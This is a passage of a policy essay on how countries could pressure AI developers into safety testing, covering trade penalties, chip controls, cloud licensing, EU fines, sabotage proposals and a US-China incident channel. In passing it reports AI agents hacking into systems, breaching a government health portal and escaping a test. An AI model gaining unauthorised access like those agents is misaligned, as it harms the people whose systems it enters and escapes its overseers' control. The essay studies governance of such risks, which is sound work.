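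Barrett contrasts Kyoto with the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union (EU) prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, to take effect less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU tariffs were due to take effect, so the EU never imposed them.

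The economist William Nordhaus applied the idea of a penalty to climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a club would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they imported from non-members. A uniform tariff avoids the difficult task of calculating how much carbon each product caused. Barrett notes that two identical products from one country can have very different carbon footprints. In Nordhaus's simulations, clubs without penalties were stable only if they required very little. Small tariffs were enough to hold together a large club that made deep cuts in emissions, though keeping countries in became harder as the required carbon price rose.

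### How large the penalty must be

The same reasoning applies to the ten-party model. A party that stays out saves 10 and forgoes 3, so it gains 7 however many others have joined. A penalty of more than 7 on every outsider therefore makes joining the better choice.

The table compares a fixed penalty of 8 with a penalty that grows by 1 for each member, as it might if every member closed its market to outsiders.

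| Parties already in | Outsider gets with no penalty | Outsider gets with a penalty of 8 | Outsider gets if each member adds a penalty of 1 | A party that joins gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| 7 | 21 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 | 27 | 19 | 18 | 20 |

With the fixed penalty, joining is the better choice in every row. With the growing penalty, joining is better only once eight parties have joined, so a group of five has trouble attracting a sixth. A small coalition therefore needs something that few countries control and many need. Advanced chips fit that description better than access to any one country's customers.

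Shutting out a refuser also hurts the members, who lose sales and suppliers. They lose very little if the penalty works, because nobody is then left outside to punish. Suppose nine parties have joined, and shutting out the tenth costs each of them 0.5. Each would gain 3 if the tenth gave in. If we count only one year's costs and gains, exclusion is worthwhile when it has more than a one in six chance of bringing the refuser in. If the refuser looks sure to hold out, the members will be tempted to drop the penalty, and a refuser that expects this has little to fear. Barrett warns that strong trade restrictions in climate treaties may lack both credibility and legitimacy.

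### Closing markets to uncertified countries

The most detailed plan for using trade in this way is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that met minimum safety standards and a regulator able to enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

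Similar arrangements exist in aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, publishes "grey" and "black" lists of countries whose controls are weak.

Under this plan, each country's regulator would oversee its own developers, and the international body would check the regulator. The United States wouldn't have to let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic, and China wouldn't have to let American inspectors into DeepSeek. This avoids the biggest obstacle to cross-testing, but members would have to trust a rival's regulator to report honestly on its own national champions. Countries too poor to build a regulator could ask the international body to monitor their companies directly.

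Trager and colleagues also suggest a way to stop members from leaving the punishing to others. To keep its own certificate, a country would have to write the trade bans into its law. Enforcement would then be the default, and a country that wanted to go easy on a refuser would have to get the international rules changed. But the departure of one important market could lead others to leave. Under the growing penalty in the table, if three of the ten parties left together, the remaining seven would get 11 each. Any one of them could then get 12 by leaving too, because only six members would be left to penalise it.

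Closing markets would mostly affect developers that sell abroad, so it would miss models that developers use only internally. The proposal also excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services.

Evasion would also be easy because, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, software is harder to control than physical goods. A customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model helped design a car or wrote the code in its dashboard. The members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on a similar problem when they decided not to ban goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them.

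Members could instead bar the AI services themselves. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) propose in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that democracies form a coalition that admits AI agents to its markets only if they meet verifiable safety standards. Signed digital receipts would show which version of a model did a piece of work. The receipts would help customers avoid uncertified models, but wouldn't reveal what a developer was running for itself.

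Members could also copy Nordhaus and charge a flat tariff on all of a refusing country's goods. That would reach even a country whose AI companies exported nothing. But it would also punish industries that have nothing to do with AI, and if the refuser were China or the United States, it would start a trade war that would be very costly for the members.

### Withholding chips

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries with certified AI rules buy the best chips, which would reward countries that take part and penalise those that refuse. He argues that it needs active support only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, where the key companies are. Countries that refuse couldn't avoid the restriction for long by stockpiling, because chips go out of date within a few years or even months. The agreement would also leave most of the chip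 trade unaffected, since it would restrict fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

To enforce the agreement, members would need to know where the chips were. Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors could then check a sample of chips in person. Future chips could also respond to a coded message, and the response time would show whether a chip was too far away to be where its owner claimed. Under a stronger version, each chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a digital permit.

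Restricting access to chips is also the form of pressure that governments have used most. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls export controls the most fully implemented way of enforcing AI rules through hardware. It also notes documented cases of buyers evading the controls by re-exporting chips through third countries, though analysts can sometimes detect these hidden supply chains in trade data.

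But the existing American controls give China little incentive to accept testing, because letting anyone test its models wouldn't end them. To create one, the United States would have to promise to sell China its best chips once China met the agreed standard, and China would have to believe the promise. Many people in Washington want the controls because chips strengthen a rival. Belfield himself thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. An agreement among allies could influence countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips, but it would give the most capable foreign developers no reason to submit their models.

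Withholding chips also becomes less effective over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a refuser with a tenth of a leading developer's computing power could match today's best models in about two years, if it kept up with improvements in methods. The members would have better models by then. But if today's models can already help someone build a weapon, a refuser's model with the same ability would be just as dangerous two years later. Withholding chips therefore gives defenders more time, but they still need to prepare.

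### Hosts, cloud companies and government buyers

Some developers that refuse testing give their models away, so they have no sales to block. MacCarthy suggests that the United States require cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to check that a foreign open-weight model has passed an American safety certification before hosting it. A neutral technical body would set standards on the risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would test the models.

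This would affect many ordinary business users, who want a model that runs reliably on a familiar service, but it wouldn't stop a determined user. The developer could offer the file from a home server, and users could pass copies to one another. Somebody could also upload a slightly altered version of a refused model under another name, so hosts would need a way to recognise altered versions.

A hosting ban would hurt an open-weight developer mainly by reducing its reach and its chances of winning paying customers later. It would also hurt members whose businesses use the developer's models. MacCarthy lists Perplexity, DoorDash, the coding tool Cursor and the legal company Harvey among the American businesses that use Chinese models.

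Cloud companies rent out computing power, which is more valuable to a refuser. A developer that can't buy advanced chips may still be able to use them in someone else's data centre. Under the rules that Trager and colleagues sketch, any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence and couldn't serve unlicensed developers. The operator would have to report customers that were training frontier models. A refuser could use a front company or split its work among several providers, so operators would need to know who their customers really were and compare records.

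Governments can also put pressure on developers through what they buy. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends that governments announce a preference for buying certified systems. Such a preference is quicker to arrange than a treaty, and a country can adopt it alone. It matters most to developers that want public contracts or sell to companies that have them.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) takes seriously the objection that private buyers may not care about certificates. It responds that the surrounding market and policies are what make certification effective in other sectors, so a certificate needs a purchasing rule or a law to back it. Connecticut took a small step in that direction in June 2026, when its governor signed a law that sets up a pilot programme for independent organisations to check AI systems against goals the state defines.

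Existing purchasing bans have the same flaw as the chip controls. MacCarthy reports that the US Defense Department and other agencies already bar Chinese models from government systems. These bans depend on where a model comes from. A Chinese developer that passed every American safety test would still be barred, so the bans give it no reason to take the tests.

### European fines

Only the European Union already has a law that penalizes foreign developers for refusing a test. Under the AI Act, a developer that denies the European Commission access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict the model or take it off the European market.

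For a successful company, losing the market is a larger threat than the fine. A hypothetical developer with €20 billion in yearly sales, a quarter of them in Europe, would face a fine of at most €600 million but would lose €5 billion in sales each year if it left Europe. It would probably let the Commission test its models. If only 2% of its sales, or €400 million, came from Europe, the developer might prefer to leave.

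A fine works only on a company with assets or business in Europe. A foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no European office could ignore the fine, though European companies that built products on its model would still have to obey the law. A developer can also keep its best model out of the European market, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

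The law's strictest duties may also miss some capable models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, these duties apply to a model if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴, less than half the threshold. The Commission can apply the duties to a model below the threshold, but it has to notice the model and justify the decision. As training becomes more efficient, it will have to do this more often.

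### Refusers that can bear the cost

These penalties all work best against a refuser that depends on the members. A country with a large home market and its own chips may choose to accept them. Suppose exclusion lowers such a country's payoff in the ten-party model by only 3, instead of 8. If the other nine take part, it gets 24 by staying out and 20 by joining, so it stays out.

The members could make up the difference with a reward worth more than 4, since the incentive to join depends on the total gap between being inside and being outside. They might offer chips, help with the cost of testing or more time to comply. The Montreal Protocol similarly combined trade limits with money and a grace period. For China, which has a large home market and already faces controls on the best chips, a reward would probably have to provide most of the incentive.

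The United States would be even harder to pressure. European rules can reach American developers because they earn money in Europe. But withholding chips without American help would require Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to act together against a country they rely on for security, which is very unlikely. A testing regime could therefore use chip restrictions, the most powerful lever on the list, only if the United States supported it.

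No penalty can recall the copies of a model once its weights are published. Catalini and colleagues point out that open weights have already put significant potential for harm into the world. A penalty can still influence what a developer does next. If Moonshot expected to lose its foreign hosting and rented chips for publishing an untested model, it might submit the next one for testing before releasing it. Members would need to state the penalty before a model is published and apply it to the developer's later models and services, because a ban on the model already released would come too late.

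Governments may also use safety as an excuse to protect their own companies. MacCarthy compares a possible ban on Chinese models with the very high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. He doubts that other countries would join a boycott. In June 2026 the US government showed it could remove American models from foreign markets overnight, so a country that gave up Chinese models would depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

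The best defence against a charge of protectionism is to apply the same test to everyone. The Montreal Protocol exempted non-members from its trade restrictions if they met its limits, and MacCarthy wants his certification to cover both American and Chinese models. The current American scheme would not meet that standard, because it reportedly exempts American open-weight models from testing. If the United States blocked untested Chinese models while its own companies published untested ones, other governments would be right to make the charge.

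Exclusion could also push refusers into building a rival bloc. A country that can't buy chips has more reason to make them, and other excluded countries become its customers. There are already signs of such a split. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities have told users to remove Anthropic's models, and that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users.

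Belfield answers that existing export controls already create the same incentives, and that his plan would at least offer excluded countries a way back. In 2024, he judged that smuggling was relatively small and that a Chinese supply chain for the best chips was years if not decades away. Catalini and colleagues are less confident and call such controls "structurally transient", because better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs.

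Both could be right about different periods. Pressure that works for five years may be worth using if the members spend those years preparing for what comes after. But a refuser that depends on the members may learn to do without them once it is cut off, and then keep advancing while they stop to test. This was less of a problem with CFCs. Members were already developing substitutes, so an excluded country had little to gain from the old chemicals, whereas an excluded AI power would be working on a technology that becomes more valuable each year.

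Penalties therefore look most useful against companies and middle-sized states that want foreign customers or chips. Against a superpower, they are more likely to help as part of a bargain, and only if the superpower can end them by complying.

### From sanctions to sabotage

Some proposals go much further than trade measures. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at all mental tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training with more than 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than R1 used. Only members could own large clusters of AI chips, and inspectors would monitor those clusters.

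Under the treaty, a technical body would test the models, so rivals wouldn't need to examine each other's. Members would get access to another country's models only if the owner agreed.

Under the draft agreement, countries that refused to sign would lose access to chips and chip-making equipment. If there were credible evidence that one of these countries was trying to build superintelligence, members would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the country's chips or destroy its data centres by military force.

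To leave, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards. The draft cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain dominance through AI, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres, and that each state would hold back because it knew this. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

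Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat to retaliate after a visible attack. A state that used force against data centres to stop dangerous AI development would have to strike first, based on what it believed someone else's computers were doing. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A state that feared an attack would also have reason to hide or bury its data centres, which would make them harder to inspect.

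Scher and colleagues acknowledge that forceful measures could escalate, and their draft agreement requires members to keep them proportionate and explain them publicly. Members would also promise not to retaliate against measures that followed these rules. But a country that refused to sign would not have made that promise, and it might have nuclear weapons.

Bombing a data centre to stop an untested model could increase the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the bombing has a 5% chance of starting a war that would be just as bad. The attack would more than double the danger even if it destroyed every copy of the model, and a single copy on a drive in another building would be enough to restart the project.

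## Proposals that would include both the United States and China

Threats alone probably won't bring a superpower into a testing regime, so companies, scholars and governments have proposed arrangements that both the United States and China could join voluntarily. The proposals differ most in what would happen to a country or developer that refused to join.

Trump has already ruled out the United States and China opening up their AI to each other. In September 2026, the day after his summit with Xi Jinping ended, he claimed that the United States led China in AI by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026). The country in the lead would normally raise this objection to cross-testing, which in this case would reveal more to China than to the United States.

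But a lead that long would also give the United States time to test its own models. If testing delayed each generation of models by two months and China didn't depend on copying, a 12-month lead would last six generations. ChinaTalk's lower estimate of seven to nine months would last three or four.

### A watchdog with both powers as members

In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global AI body that the United States would lead and China would join. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg story, lists the body's main tasks as setting safety benchmarks, sharing information about risks and weaknesses, and coordinating policy on high-risk uses. Such a body is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to count uranium, but OpenAI's proposal, as reported, includes no inspectors and no penalty for staying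 out.

Countries would join for the information and for a say in the benchmarks. Anyone could use the published benchmarks, so the main benefit reserved for members would be the private warnings. A government that hears early about a flaw in hospital software can get it repaired before attackers find it. But another member's spies could use the same warning to break in, so governments would probably withhold the most useful warnings.

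Belfield's version of the agency would do more. It would monitor national regulators and align their rules, which could include risk assessments, reports on how data centres use their chips, and official approval before a model's release. His chip agreement would back up the agency by cutting off any refuser's supply of the best chips. OpenAI's version requires less, so China could join it more easily but would also lose little by leaving.

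About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a narrower body in an open letter on 13 October. It would set standards for containing models with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents. According to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, the signatories want developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first. They also want independent oversight because they don't think voluntary promises are enough.

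The containment standards would apply to testers as well as developers. Under them, Britain's AI Security Institute would have had to redesign its July test, in which it deliberately gave models internet access.

A registry could collect information even about developers that refuse to take part. Testers need a developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, but victims can report an incident without it. Australia, for example, announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The registry would still miss break-ins that nobody noticed, and victims can't always tell whose agent attacked them.

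Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, says the AI Act is already enough to deal with rogue AI. But the European Commission's testing powers cover models on the European market, and an agent that escapes from a test elsewhere can attack European computers without ever being on sale in Europe.

Governments made other proposals at the United Nations in September. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that Germany and Singapore called for mandatory testing and incident reporting, and that Türkiye called for a UN convention. More than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, supported a declaration urging governments to explore whether the world needs a new AI institution. The UN has already launched a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue open to every country, but neither tests models.

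*Look to the Skies* suggests aviation as a better model than nuclear weapons, because aviation's rules have kept up with new technology while the industry grew. Countries can also refuse to let a plane land if its operator doesn't follow the rules, but a developer that uses an AI model only inside its own company doesn't need anyone's permission.

### Starting with American companies

Two of the best-known industry proposals would begin in the United States and bring in China later. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers.

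OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on creating an AI standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported no consensus on how to proceed. Aidan Gomez of Cohere had just accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

FINRA has power over brokers because American law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to it. Without a similar law, an AI developer could leave the standards body as soon as it failed a test. In Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves, and that rules also have to make companies fix what the testers find.

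Even if an American body made testing compulsory, it would have no direct power over a Chinese developer that did no business in the United States. Hassabis wants the US government to lead on shared international standards, but China would have little reason to accept standards it hadn't helped to write.

Amodei also leaves China until the last of his three steps. For that step he proposes several possible levels of agreement, from bans on narrow uses of AI, to shared pre-release testing, to a limit on the speed of AI progress.

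Each level would need more checking than the one before. Testers can examine a finished model in a few weeks, but a speed limit requires monitoring developers all year. Amodei considers evaluators inside companies the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He also treats verification as a serious problem for agreements with authoritarian governments, which would have to let the evaluators in.

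In November Amodei described the international step as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also supports restrictions on chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China would therefore lose access to the best chips whether it refused or cooperated. If it cooperated, American progress would slow. This would help a country that is behind, but less so if its developers learn from each new American model.

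Chinese state media criticized Anthropic's call to slow AI development. China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). The Toda Peace Institute, in *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, argues that a closed group would struggle to achieve verification or legitimacy. It adds that a biological weapon threatens people whichever side their government is on.

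The Toda objection is strongest for deliberate misuse. Testing by developers in democracies alone could still prevent many accidents.

### What Beijing proposes

Chinese officials prefer to include every country from the start. The Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports testing AI according to its level of risk and holding UN discussions about an international institution to govern it. It also opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its provisional home. An action plan the government published at the same time called for risk testing, shared information about threats and help for developing countries.

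Members of such an organisation would gain technology, training and a voice in the rules. Those that refused to join would lose only these benefits, because China's opposition to unilateral coercion rules out most of the trade penalties that might deter refusal. The UN Security Council could impose penalties instead, but China and the United States can each veto them.

In November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning repeated Beijing's general call for international cooperation on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). Although China Daily attacked Amodei, it also wrote that the United States and China should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone.

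China's domestic policy may matter more than any of these statements. Officials from its internet regulator and its main planning agency have gone to Chinese labs to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. If China held back its strongest open-weight models, fewer dangerous models would spread with no way to recall them, but foreign testers would also lose their easiest way of examining Chinese AI.

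### Agreements with the power to stop a developer

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require close oversight of AI development above a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and, unlike today's International Network, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

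A pause order would bind only countries that had joined. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further than that. Its members would ban developing superintelligence at home and would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, other members' reasonable measures to prevent it in countries outside the treaty. A country that refused to join therefore couldn't rely on a friendly member to protect its project.

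Martin and Kelly put more weight on independent audits. They believe both countries gain from mutual restraint. If so, the natural penalty for refusing is that the other side stops holding back. This would not stop a third country with a capable developer from benefiting from American and Chinese restraint without offering any of its own.

| Proposal | Who would check what | What members would gain | What a refuser would lose | Stage reached |
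|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's US-led body | Members would share benchmarks | Warnings and a say in the benchmarks | The warnings | OpenAI backed it in May 2026 |
| The scientists' body | Independent overseers would check containment | Common standards and a record of incidents | No stated penalty | Open letter, October 2026 |
| Hassabis's standards body | An American organisation would test models before release | A common test | Little, unless a law made membership compulsory | Three companies were working on it in September 2026 |
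| Amodei's plan | Evaluators inside companies, then shared testing with China | Slower progress by rivals | That restraint (China would be denied chips either way) | Anthropic has begun the first step |
| Martin and Kelly's model | Independent auditors would check development and deployment | Restraint by the other power | That restraint | Published in November 2026 |
| China's cooperation organisation | Its action plan supports risk testing | Technology, training and a voice | Those benefits | China proposed it in July 2025 |
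| The superintelligence ban | Members would verify a ban on development | Protection from superintelligence | Protection from outside interference | Draft text |

The proposals in the table rely on public institutions, auditors or independent evaluators, not on rivals examining each other's models, which is the approach Musk proposes. This suggests that few people designing a regime expect cross-testing to sustain it.

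### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have agreed on much less than any of these plans would require. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The summit that followed produced a "US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But *Before the first AI crisis*, by Steve Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

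War on the Rocks classes these steps as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick message could persuade Beijing that it was an accident. Before that message could help, three things would have to happen:

1. The developer would have to notice the incident and tell its government.
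2. The government would have to decide that it was serious enough to report.
3. Somebody in the other country would have to understand the warning and act on it.

A warning could easily fail to reach Washington. Delo points out that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, although some states have such laws. The September accord between Trump and the companies commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. A White House task force, which is not a regulator, is working on a reporting system.

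A reporting law would help only after a company had recognised the problem. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let its hacking test continue despite an alert.

The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it has divided AI oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical skills. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand a company's internal records or access to its most advanced models.

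Experts also disagree about what would be serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would have met Triolo's standard but probably not Chan's, because the damage was small.

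As late as 17 November, public statements hadn't explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Even with those details settled, a government might prefer to say nothing. Suppose an American agent breaks into Chinese computers. Warning Beijing costs Washington 2 in embarrassment and revealed secrets. If Washington keeps quiet and China traces the break-in anyway, there is a 10% chance that Beijing mistakes it for an attack and retaliates, which would cost the United States 50. (These numbers are invented.)

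If China is certain to trace the break-in, Washington loses 5 on average by staying silent, so it should send the warning. If China has only a 20% chance of tracing it, Washington loses 1 on average by staying silent, which is better than sending the warning. The two choices are equally good when the chance is 40%.

The channel would therefore mostly carry reports of incidents that the other side was likely to discover, and few reports of near misses, which testers could also learn from. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. In the example, if confidentiality rules reduced the harm a warning does to Washington from 2 to 0.5, Washington should send one whenever China has more than a 10% chance of tracing the break-in.

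### What November produced

The November talks briefly looked as if they might include testing. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

Ten days later, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed on a different matter, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement belongs on the lowest of Amodei's levels, which covers limits on narrow uses. Each country has to take the other's word that a person is involved.

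Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Meanwhile, on 16 November the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations. But he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. That opposition would be hard to reconcile with a testing regime that has binding international rules.

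### Small steps or binding limits

Supporters of small steps think little else is possible for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support, according to VOA. He still sees value in talks because they could help both governments understand the risks.

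Robert Trager, who led the earlier plan for certifying countries, wrote in Foreign Affairs in December 2026 that there is currently little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He recommends a new international body to set standards, modeled on the boards that govern global finance. China has practical reasons to be interested. Trager reports that the Chinese company Tencent, like several American developers, has found its own AI agents hacking into computer systems.

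Standards make it easier to defend later penalties against developers that refuse to take part, though they don't stop those developers. A country that wants to exclude untested models first needs a test that other countries accept. Otherwise its ban will look like protectionism.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) recommends doing the technical work on verification now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between experts. The nuclear record gives some support to starting with methods. The American and Soviet governments argued for years over how to measure explosions before their joint experiment helped bring the test ban treaty into force. If AI negotiators wait for a political opening to start this work, the models they want to control may be obsolete by the time they have a method.

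People who want binding limits reply that small steps can use up the time they are supposed to provide. A hotline doesn't slow developers down, and a standards body can spend years on definitions while they release new models every few weeks. Governments can also use talks about methods to delay limits, as some American officials did with nuclear tests. An agreement that requires almost nothing can attract every country without making anyone much safer.

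Which side is right depends partly on why the two countries are racing. The earlier example of two equal labs can also describe two governments. If L, the loss that each would suffer in a disaster, is 50, each government should slow down when it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same. Small steps such as a hotline and some shared tests would change the outcome if they raised each government's estimate from 50% to 65%.

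If L is only 20, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so trust will not help. A penalty of more than 3 for racing would make slowing down the better choice in every case. Only a binding agreement could provide such a penalty, and each government would have to believe that the other could detect cheating and would impose the penalty.

Small steps could still help in the second case by changing what governments believe. If joint tests led both governments to think a disaster was more likely, or would harm them more, than they had thought, they might stop wanting to race. If the models passed, the tests could have the opposite effect.

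Supporters of a halt and supporters of small steps disagree less about what to do first than their goals suggest. Some supporters of a halt also recommend starting with transparency, confidence-building and work on verification, then adding commitments gradually. They differ mainly in wanting agreement from the start that the limits are the eventual goal.

A joint American and Chinese test of an open-weight model would be an easy first step. Both countries can already download such models, so neither would have to reveal a secret one, and the International Network's first exercise has shown which details of method the testers would need to agree on. The next step would be harder, because one country would have to submit a model that the other couldn't download.
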